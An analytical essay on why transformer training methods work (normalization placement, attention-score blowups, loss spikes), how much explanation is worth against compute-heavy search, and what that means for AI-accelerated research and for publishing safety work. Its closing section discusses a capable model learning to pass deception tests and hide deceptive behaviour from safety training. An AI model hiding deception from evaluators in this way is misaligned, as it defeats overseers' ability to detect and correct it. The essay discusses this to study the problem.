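Each block of a transformer adds its output to a running total, and a normalization step rescales the signal to a standard size. The original transformer of 2017 normalized the total after every addition, which researchers call post-norm. In pre-norm, the total stays as it is and each block normalizes only the copy that it reads:

post-norm: xₗ₊₁ = LN(xₗ + F(xₗ))

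pre-norm: xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + F(LN(xₗ))

Here x is the running total, F the block's computation and LN the normalization.

Post-norm models were hard to train. Alexei Baevski and Michael Auli switched to pre-norm in 2018 to make training more stable, and OpenAI used it for GPT-2 in early 2019. A comparison published later that year found that pre-norm worked better in most settings, but post-norm worked better for translation with plenty of data. According to Lourie and colleagues, *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues) settled the matter only in 2020, nearly three years after the original design, by giving a theoretical reason to prefer pre-norm.

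The analysis concerns the network before training starts. Each normalization step divides the gradient passing back through it by the size of the step's input. In a pre-norm network, the running total grows with every block, so with L layers the final normalization receives a signal about √L times larger and shrinks the gradients by about that factor. In a post-norm network, the total returns to its standard size after each block, so the gradients near the output stay large however deep the network is. A high learning rate then makes the last layers unstable. Developers avoided this with a learning-rate warm-up. In one translation test, a post-norm model scored about 34 with a warm-up and 8.45 without.

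The proof assumes a single attention head, attention spread evenly over all tokens, and random inputs. Real models with 6 to 14 layers in each half still had gradients of the predicted relative sizes.

Two months later, *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) argued that unbalanced gradients were not the root cause. It attributed the difficulty to layers that depend heavily on their own block's output rather than on the sum passed on from earlier layers. This dependence amplifies small changes in the parameters into large changes in the model's output. Developers kept using pre-norm while the explanation was in dispute, and some had adopted it before there was one. The gain from pre-norm therefore passes the replacement test easily, because a developer who knew only that it gave better results would have made the same choice.

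Lourie and colleagues show how a search could have found that out. They trained post-norm models with 511 random settings at 4 million parameters, 512 at 34 million and 128 at 134 million, and pre-norm models with 128 settings at each size. These 1,535 runs use as much compute as 4.6 runs at a billion parameters, which would cost about $1,250 at the H800 prices used earlier. They fitted scaling laws to the results from the two smaller sizes and checked them at the largest. Pre-norm scaled better over this range, and good settings became much more common as the models grew. With post-norm, many settings remained stuck at a worse loss even at the largest size.

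The extrapolation was less clear, because post-norm eventually overtook pre-norm unless the two curves shared a loss floor. The team chose pre-norm because it did better near the data and was easier to tune. That was reasonable, but they already knew which design the field had settled on. They tested four times as many settings for post-norm as for pre-norm at the two smaller sizes. Still, a team in 2017 might have taken the crossing curves as a reason to build a large post-norm model. It would also have needed someone to suggest pre-norm, and more than fifty times the compute of a 10¹⁹ FLOP run, which was large at the time.

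### Failures that appear only in large runs

Teams that train large transformers have reported failures that did not occur in smaller models with the same hyperparameters. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu et al., 2023) reproduced two of these failures in small models by training them at higher learning rates, up to 0.3.

One training failure begins in attention, where the network scores how well each token matches the others and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights. A lead of 10 points gives one token about 22,000 times the weight of the next. If the scores keep growing, each token attends to only one other, and training fails. Each score is a product of two lists of numbers, the query and the key, which both depend on the parameters. The researchers suspect that the scores grow so large because they scale with the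 square of the parameters' size. QK-norm prevents this by normalizing both lists. With it, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3.

The other failure affects the scores from which the model computes its prediction. The probabilities depend only on the differences between these scores, so they can all drift down together without changing the prediction. In a model with just 2.4 million parameters, the scores drifted until training became unstable. A small penalty called z-loss holds their overall level steady. Google had introduced it for PaLM, its 2022 language model with 540 billion parameters, and it worked in the small models too.

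Wortsman and colleagues also predicted a failure. They measured the largest attention score early in training, plotted it against model size, and fitted a curve for each learning rate. Every run with a score above 10,000 had diverged, and the curve for a learning rate of 0.01 crossed that level at the next model size, 4.8 billion parameters. When they trained a model of that size without QK-norm, it diverged, and its largest score was close to the forecast.

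The forecast came from a fitted curve, but it still depended on explanation, because the researchers had to know what to plot. A curve fitted to the losses of smaller models that trained normally would probably have predicted a normal result for the larger one. To test whether high scores are themselves harmful, the researchers also forced the scores to a chosen size in a network with 10 million parameters. The loss got worse when the scores reached around 1,000, and by 10,000 the network predicted text less well than a model that looks only at the previous token.

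The same method revealed a problem that few people had documented. Adam divides the average gradient by its typical size plus a tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁸, which prevents division by zero. In larger models the gradients shrink towards that constant, and once the two are equal, the update is half as large as it should be. Lowering the constant to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3. The explanation came after the measurement. The signal entering the final normalization grows, so the normalization shrinks the gradients, as in the analysis by Xiong and colleagues.

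### What developers do about these failures

Many large models now include the remedies from the start. Zhou and colleagues use QK-norm in their mixture-of-experts models, and AI2 trained its OLMo 2 models with QK-norm, z-loss and a lower Adam constant than before. A developer can copy a standard remedy without knowing why it works.

QK-norm was impractical for Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2, because K2's attention stores its keys in a compressed form. The team instead monitored the largest score in each attention head and scaled down that head's query and key weights whenever the score exceeded 100. It reported training the trillion-parameter model on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. Knowing what QK-norm was for helped the team find an alternative, whereas a rule to "add QK-norm" would have been useless to them.

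Wortsman and colleagues also discuss sudden loss spikes, a different problem that they did not reproduce. PaLM's loss spiked about 20 times during training. Each time, Google's team went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps earlier and skipped a few hundred batches of data. This worked, but the team could not explain why. The same batches caused no spike when training reached them from a different checkpoint, so bad data alone did not cause the spikes.

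Later work on the edge of stability offers an explanation for the spikes. As the loss surface steepens, Adam's running average of gradient sizes may adjust too slowly, so the updates stay too large until the parameters reach a flatter region. Averaging over fewer steps lets Adam adjust faster and prevents the spikes, a remedy practitioners had already found by trial and error.

### Where a fitted rule falls short

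An explanation can help a developer see when a rule will stop holding. The mechanism behind pre-norm suggests its limits, which can't be seen from the ranking that favours it. Pre-norm keeps gradients small because the running total grows, but this growth also means that each later block changes the total by a smaller proportion. Xiong and colleagues calculate that in an untrained network, the total after 100 layers is about 7 to 12 times its starting size. *SiameseNorm* (2026) identifies this dilution of later blocks as the reason pre-norm models make poor use of extra depth.

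At ByteDance, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, worked out why very deep post-norm models fail and then removed the cause. At the start of training, a block's output is about as large as the total it joins. The sum is then √2 times too large, and the normalization that corrects it also divides the gradient by √2. After 64 such steps, the gradient along the main path is about four billion times smaller. Chen and Wei multiply the old total by the number of steps, L, before each addition, so that the block's output is small by comparison. The gradient then changes by

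(1 + 1/L²)^(−L/2)

over the whole network, which for 64 steps is a loss of less than 1%.

Their finished design beat pre-norm by an average of 3.0 points across 14 benchmarks at 1,024 layers. When they tuned the learning rate for each design, on a 256-layer model trained on 10 billion tokens, the lead was 1.2 points across six benchmarks. Other recent results also show that the old ranking does not always hold. In *SpanNorm* (2026), several designs that mix the two placements beat pre-norm in a 5-billion-parameter model. *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (2026) found pre-norm and post-norm nearly tied in ordinary training, but post-norm ahead when the developer starts with a shallow network and adds layers in stages.

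Even the labels can mislead someone who has only the ranking. *LayerRoPE* (2026), a study of normalization in 16 released models, lists OLMo 2 as post-norm. But OLMo 2 normalizes each block's output before adding it to the running total, so the total itself stays unnormalized, which is what makes pre-norm stable.

An explanation can also produce a wrong rule when it covers only one of several mechanisms. Xiong and colleagues concluded in 2020 that pre-norm models do not need a warm-up, and this held in their tests on translation and on BERT, an early language model. But in experiments by Wortsman and colleagues, the larger pre-norm models were unstable at the highest learning rate without a long warm-up. The 2020 analysis covered gradients at the start of training, but not the time that warm-up gives the parameters to move into flatter regions of the loss.

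The two cases also show how an explanation narrows a search. Chen and Wei took the factor L from their derivation, but their first version still did worse than pre-norm. They suspected that the inputs to each block varied too much, so they let the network learn to scale them down, but this weakened the gradients. An extra normalization step solved both problems. They describe only a handful of attempts, each responding to a specific fault, though they may have left others out. A program like CARBS could have tried the extra step only if someone had listed it as an option, which nobody would have done without some idea of what was wrong. Similarly, Moonshot needed to consider only changes that would keep attention scores small.

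Explanation may help most when a frontier run goes wrong, because the developer has one failing run and nothing to compare it with. A predicted loss curve can reveal that something has happened, as it did for Cerebras, but the team still had to trace the fault to a numerical error. A developer who knows the mechanisms can use evidence from the run itself to choose a remedy, which differs for rising attention scores, drifting output scores and vanishing gradients. Going back 100 steps, which cured PaLM's spikes, would probably not cure rising attention scores, because the weights that produce them would grow again. The normalization case supports this less, since a developer can't change the placement of normalization halfway through a run. At most, the gradients in the first few steps could reveal a bad placement before much money has been spent.

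### Sutton and the case for a theory

Many AI researchers would still expect search to be more valuable than explanation. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit more computation beat methods built on human knowledge. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built in what they knew about the problem. This helped for a while, but progress levelled off, and search or learning with far more compute overtook the knowledge-based methods. Sutton thinks researchers keep repeating the mistake because they work as if their compute were fixed, when it keeps getting cheaper.

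The history of training methods partly fits this pattern. Simon and colleagues, who argue for a theory, concede that trial and error produced most current methods and that it is still unclear why some optimisers work better than others. But a chess program can evaluate millions of positions a second, while a search over training methods may need a whole training run for each evaluation. Cheaper compute makes searching with full-size runs easier only if budgets grow faster than the cost of those runs. That may be happening at Anthropic now, but it may not last.

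Sutton also objects specifically to building in people's ideas about how to play chess or recognize an object. Knowing why attention scores explode helps a developer train a larger general-purpose model, the kind of system Sutton recommends, without putting any such ideas into the network.

Simon and colleagues expect this knowledge to grow into a "learning mechanics", comparable to mechanics in physics. Researchers can measure every parameter and gradient in a training run, so in their view the obstacle is complexity. Physicists have handled complexity by describing averages and limiting cases. The ideal gas law, for example, describes a gas without tracking each molecule. Simon and colleagues also want the theory to specify its limits, so that engineers know where it stops working.

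One of their examples suggests how useful an explanation could be. Developers who train with plain gradient descent on small batches often multiply the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size. Theorists later derived this rule, like the square-root rule for Adam described earlier, by treating the updates as a random process. With a batch 16 times larger, the learning rate should therefore rise 16-fold for plain gradient descent but only 4-fold for Adam. Developers couldn't predict this difference from the rule fitted to plain gradient descent, but a few small trials with Adam would reveal it using little compute.

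So far, researchers have had more success finding training methods by trial and error, and theory has been most useful for adapting those methods to new conditions. We don't yet know whether a mature theory would also help researchers find them. Simon and colleagues list designing better optimisers from principles as an open problem.

### Understanding that nobody can read

None of these uses requires a person to follow the explanation. A developer could get the same capability from an AI system that understood training in terms no human could read. That system could still choose the right settings when conditions change, while a fitted rule may fail.

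Sutton would probably expect such a system to do better than one limited to what people can express. "The Bitter Lesson" calls the contents of minds "irredeemably complex" and recommends building agents that can make discoveries rather than agents that contain the discoveries we have already made.

Learned optimisers such as VeLO are an early example of knowledge about training that people cannot read, and VeLO transferred poorly to much larger models. Learned optimisers transferred better once they used scaling rules from μP, so the knowledge that carried over was in a form people could read. However, unlike current AI agents, VeLO could not reason or run experiments, so it is a poor guide to what a more capable system might understand.

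Simon and colleagues respond to the objection that AI will understand itself before people do. They argue that theory is already useful and that AI working alone is unlikely to solve the subject suddenly. They expect the breakthroughs to come from human scientists who work with AI. That may be right for a time, but it could be a short time, given how quickly OpenAI's agents have improved at research tasks. People also may not be able to follow the result, even if they worked with AI to produce it.

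Readability has some value for capability, because reasons make a prediction easier to check. When Wortsman and colleagues forecast that a 4.8-billion-parameter model would diverge, they could test the supposed cause in a network with 10 million parameters. If an AI system made the same forecast without reasons that anyone could examine, the direct test would be to train the large model. The developer could instead rely on the system's record with smaller models, but premise 3 of the original argument is that success at small scale may not carry over to large scale. However, the reasons only need to be clear to the checker, which could be another AI system.

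## How much transferable understanding is worth, and who gains

An explanation that carries over from small models to large ones lets a developer learn more from a cheap trial. Its value depends on how badly research needs large trials. Economists have tried to measure that need, mostly to learn whether AI systems that do AI research could set off a runaway acceleration without new chips.

### Researchers, compute and frontier experiments

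Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model progress in algorithms as something that companies produce from compute and labour:

Ȧ = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms and Ȧ the rate at which it improves. F is the research effort that a company gets from research compute K and labour L, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ depends on whether ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ allows for wasted effort when many people work in parallel. Research effort has the form

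F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising company will use σ% more compute per researcher. Adding labour alone can raise research effort without limit if σ is above 1, but only up to a maximum set by the available compute if σ is below 1. If σ is 0, companies can use the two inputs only in fixed proportions.

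Raw compute may be the wrong thing to count, because a useful experiment may have to grow along with the frontier run. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version of the model, in which the number of near-frontier experiments takes the place of K:

E = x · (research compute ÷ training compute)

The multiplier x is 1 if only full-size trials are informative, and 1,000 if a developer can extrapolate accurately from trials that use a thousandth of the compute. More efficient algorithms don't increase E, because they improve the trials and the frontier run by the same factor.

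The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and each of the 27 observations is for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu collected headcounts, pay, chip rental prices and estimates of training compute. Their only source for research compute was a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, so they applied that ratio to every company and year.

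The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58 when measured with raw compute, which means that labour replaces compute easily. The estimate is −0.10 when measured with the number of frontier experiments instead. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies that extra researchers are useless without extra frontier experiments.

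A hypothetical example shows how the same facts can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute falls tenfold while pay stays constant. A company hires ten times as many researchers and uses 1,000 times as much compute for both research and its frontier run. Compute per researcher rises 100-fold in response to a tenfold fall in the price of compute relative to labour, so the elasticity is 2. But a frontier-size experiment now costs 100 times as much. The company runs as many of these experiments as before, so the number per researcher falls tenfold. Because this is a response to a 100-fold price rise, the elasticity is 0.5.

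In the real data, too, the number of frontier experiments never changes, because Whitfill and Wu assumed a constant ratio. They warn that the frontier-experiment estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed over time. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies that research outside the final runs cost about nine times as much as those runs, rather than the third they assumed, but an error of that size would not affect the elasticity if it were constant.

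The raw-compute estimate is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the estimate fell to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1. They also point out that adding training compute to the regression changes the estimate, which should not happen if raw compute is the right input. That test is weaker than it sounds, because they had calculated research compute from training compute.

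Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu, call these estimates inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They are also unsure whether larger frontier runs increase the need for experimental compute. They suggest that companies randomly vary the labour and compute each team gets or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

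### What a better multiplier buys

Whitfill and Wu keep x fixed, so their data contain no information about its size. An explanation is useful to a developer mainly because it might raise x.

A developer with a research budget for ten frontier runs can run ten full-size trials, or 1,000 smaller trials that each cost 1% as much. If the results of the small trials carried over perfectly to full size, x would be 100.

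Now suppose that the results of small trials carry over imperfectly to full size. The developer tests a different option in each trial and adopts the one with the best score. If the options' true benefits at full size follow a bell curve, the best of 10 full-size trials is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical option, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 better. With 1,000 small trials, the winner's average advantage is 3.2 standard deviations multiplied by the correlation between small and full-size results.

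| Correlation | Average benefit of the winner among 1,000 small trials | Full-size trials that would do as well | Implied x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 12 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 130 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 340 | 34 |
| 1.0 | 3.2 | 1,000 | 100 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand small trials are hardly better than ten large ones. Running ten times as many small trials would raise the winner's benefit only from 1.6 to 1.9, whereas raising the correlation to 0.8 would bring it to 2.6. A developer in this position should much prefer making its trials more reliable to running more of them.

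Scaling laws and other fitted rules provide part of that reliability without an explanation of why they work. If they bring the correlation to 0.8 and an explanation then raises it to 0.9, the explanation adds 0.3 standard deviations. If one standard deviation is a 10% gain in compute efficiency, that saves about 3% of the training compute, or $15 million on a $500 million run. That is the saving from one choice, and a developer makes a great many, although their benefits overlap.

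In a real case of this kind, Wang and colleagues used a low learning rate to rank datasets and found that the correlation rose from about 0.75 to 0.92. In a search over 1,000 options, that rise would increase the winner's benefit from about 2.4 to 3.0 standard deviations.

An explanation might instead let the developer use smaller trials. If trials at 0.1% of the cost were as reliable as full-size ones, the same budget would buy 10,000, and the winner's benefit would rise from 3.2 to 3.9. That is a smaller increase than the 1.7 gained by going from 10 trials to 1,000. Returns would fall more slowly if the developer could combine many improvements instead of keeping one winner, but it would still run out of good options to test.

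The value of a higher x also depends on the amount of labour. The next table shows the effect of a tenfold rise in x, calculated from the formula for research effort with equal weights on labour and experiments.

| Labour available | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 2.58 |
|---|---|---|
| In balance with experiments | 1.8× | 4.6× |
| 100 times as much | 9.2× | 1.3× |

Abundant AI labour could make explanation either much more valuable or nearly worthless to a developer, depending on how easily labour can replace experiments, which nobody has measured well. If labour cannot easily replace them, a tenfold rise in x does little while researchers are scarce, but is worth almost the full factor of ten once AI agents make labour abundant and experiments become the limit. If labour replaces experiments easily, abundant agents can manage without them and a higher x hardly matters.

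More research effort does not directly produce better models. As a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled each year. On those figures, permanently doubling research effort would eventually make training twice as efficient as it would otherwise have been by the same date, but progress would then return to its old pace.

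### Replies to the compute bottleneck

In Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, Tom Davidson doubts that experiments limit research as tightly as sceptics claim. Some sceptics borrow the elasticity from other industries. One estimate for US manufacturing is about 0.7, which with equal weights would cap the speedup at around six times today's pace, however many AI researchers a company had. Davidson reports that other economic estimates put the cap anywhere from 2 to 100 times today's pace.

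These figures come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas AI could change it by many orders of magnitude. They describe the effect of more workers, but not of workers who think faster or better. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because companies eventually find methods that suit the inputs they have. Davidson considers a cap below 10 implausible, because an unlimited supply of excellent researchers could choose better ideas, design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. This judgement comes partly from conversations with AI researchers, and a sceptic could still accept a low cap. Davidson adds that progress needs only one route that avoids heavy experiments, such as better data or better software around the model.

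Davidson gives two answers to the objection about near-frontier experiments. First, developers might extrapolate from trials that use an ever smaller fraction of their compute, and so keep raising x. Second, if research depended on near-frontier experiments, progress in algorithms should have slowed over the past decade, because frontier runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute and the number of such experiments that anyone could run fell sharply. Davidson sees no sign that progress slowed.

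That history is quite good evidence that x has risen, since developers got steady progress from fewer large experiments per year. But it's hard to tell how steady the progress was. If the gains from a few methods grow with compute, as Gundlach and colleagues concluded, measured efficiency would have kept improving as runs got larger, even if researchers were discovering less and less.

Anson Ho, in a newsletter post for Epoch AI, builds on the same point. Existing models of runaway progress leave out the contribution of larger training runs, and so may exaggerate what research effort can do alone. Ho finds the argument for a compute bottleneck suggestive but the evidence shaky, because that evidence relies heavily on one set of very small experiments. Researchers might get around the bottleneck by finding methods that work far better at today's scale, or many methods that bring large gains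 at any scale. Ho guesses that such methods are hard to find, since people would otherwise have found them already, but thinks that better data might be an exception.

Davidson and Ho disagree less than their emphasis suggests. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance of at least five orders of magnitude of software progress within a year without new hardware. Ho gives about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude in a year.

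Ho's bottleneck is a shortage of training compute, and an explanation cannot make up for that as it can for a shortage of trials. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With A at 100 and T at 10, better algorithms add nothing, while ten times the compute raises capability a hundredfold. A developer in that position could know which method would win at a larger scale and still gain nothing until it could pay for the run. They note, however, that researchers may have found so many methods that win at larger scales only because they expected compute to keep growing.

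### Leaders and followers

A frontier developer that finds an explanation can run fewer trials on its next model, but it has usually paid for many trials to find it. A follower that reads the result avoids those trials too. Suppose the leader spends $4.5 billion on exploration and $500 million on final runs, roughly OpenAI's split in 2024. A follower that could avoid two-thirds of the exploration would pay $2 billion for a comparable model instead of $5 billion.

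A developer building on another's published work often needs only the recipe. It can copy a data mixture or a normalization step without knowing the reasons, as long as its own model is similar enough. The reasons become useful when its architecture is different or its budget is much smaller, as when Moonshot could not use QK-norm and had to find another way to control attention scores. Publishing an explanation therefore helps a wider range of developers than publishing a recipe, although those that cannot afford a frontier run still cannot build a frontier model.

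Sharing can also speed up the whole field. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research. In the model, the loop can amplify itself across organisations that share improvements, even when it would fade inside each organisation alone.

Developers' secrecy is some evidence of what transferable understanding is worth. Between August and October 2026, staff from the non-profit METR examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed its researchers. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but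 considered that figure very uncertain.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, whose full statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would risk giving others a "roadmap" for going faster, and that this would worsen the risks METR worries about. McCandlish also called the information commercially sensitive and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

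Anthropic evidently thinks competitors could use what it removed. But a company preparing to sell shares has reasons to guard every kind of secret, and the removed material could be recipes and measurements rather than explanations. If AI use accounts for most of the acceleration, the roadmap may be mostly about how to organise research around AI agents and have little to do with why training works.

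METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. The public cannot judge the reasoning because, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

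One published comparison bears on the elasticity. Staff who used the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, yet the company as a whole sped up only about twofold. In the formula for research effort, again with equal weights and with experiments held fixed, 12 times as much labour gives a speedup of 1.8 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 5.3 at an elasticity of 2.58. The company's speedup is closer to the first figure, which weakly supports the view that labour cannot easily replace experiments. METR gives the ratings very little weight because staff answered informal polls with little effort, and exaggerated ratings would produce the same gap.

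### Explanations sought for safety

Safety researchers have argued for years about whether their explanations help the wrong people. The debate began with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations inside a trained network produce its behaviour. Hobbhahn and Chan found no general answer in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). They thought the decision to publish should depend mainly on how much a piece of work helps alignment compared with capabilities.

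Readers disagreed with the post in both directions. One thought researchers should share less widely, for instance through invited workshops, because improving capabilities seems easier than understanding them and attracts far more people and money. Another doubted that interpretability was especially likely to raise capabilities. This reader thought researchers should hold back a result if they have a specific reason to think it dangerous, as physicists did with some work on nuclear fission, but don't need a general policy of caution.

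A new architecture called H3, which replaces most of a transformer's attention layers, had helped to start the argument. Researchers at Anthropic had described circuits in transformers, called induction heads, that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. H3's designers built a small artificial task from this behaviour. Earlier designs of the same type failed the task, so H3's designers added the operations those designs lacked. A higher x means more cases like this one, where an explanation from interpretability led to a very cheap trial whose result carried over to language models.

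A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post about H3, wrote that the example should not change anyone's view much. The example looks a little more important now, because the better-known Mamba architecture built on H3, and Nvidia and others have released large models that combine Mamba layers with attention. Even so, researchers had tested networks on similar recall tasks since at least 2014, and might have designed something like H3 without the work on induction heads.

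How useful an explanation is beyond its original purpose depends on its subject. Explanations of optimisation and stability apply directly to capability, because a method that prevents divergence or finds a better learning rate works the same way whatever the model is for. A safety researcher who studies training dynamics to predict when a model's behaviour will suddenly change might also discover how to train it more cheaply. Large developers have probably tested many of these ideas already, so such a paper would likely help followers more than leaders.

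Explanations of how data affects a model probably carry the greatest risk, because developers have so little theory to guide their choice of data. A tool that traces deceptive answers to particular training documents could also trace mathematical skill to others, using the same calculation with a different test set. A developer could then use the results to decide what data to buy or generate next.

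Explaining why a model acquired one unwanted trait does less to help developers build more capable models. Suppose a researcher shows that a model flatters users because human raters preferred agreeable answers. A developer can then collect better ratings and make a more pleasant product, but this does not reduce the compute needed to reach any level of ability. The main exception is a finding that generalises, such as an explanation of why training on one kind of answer changes behaviour in unrelated situations. Developers could use that to teach skills as well as to remove faults.

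Researchers have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Some have proposed a network of people from different organisations who would share findings freely and promise not to use them to advance the frontier. It would have to include people at the leading developers, which train the models that most need the safety work, but those companies would have an obvious reason to use whatever their employees learned. Secrecy also makes oversight harder. The details that Anthropic withheld as useful to competitors were often the ones outsiders needed to check METR's conclusions.

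### Safety methods also have to carry over

Most safety research also uses small models, and a method that works on them can fail on the model people will use. One method that Anthropic's agents found failed in this way on Claude Sonnet 4. The agents' later methods for reducing bad behaviour did carry over, but only to somewhat larger models.

Many safety methods are applied in post-training, so the cost of testing them at scale is often a smaller problem than whether the score can be trusted. If a new optimiser fails at scale, the loss goes up and the developer returns to the old one. But if training against deception fails in a capable model, the model may have learned to pass the test for deception, and its score would look the same as if the training had worked.

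Full-size search cannot separate models that lack deceptive behaviour from models that hide it, however much compute the developer has, because it would select the best hiders along with the models that lack it. Small models may not help either if they are not capable enough to deceive anyone. An explanation of why a method removes deceptive behaviour rather than hiding it would let a developer look for the predicted change inside the large model. Explanation may therefore be the only way to interpret a safety trial, whereas for capability it mostly saves trials that the developer could in principle have run.
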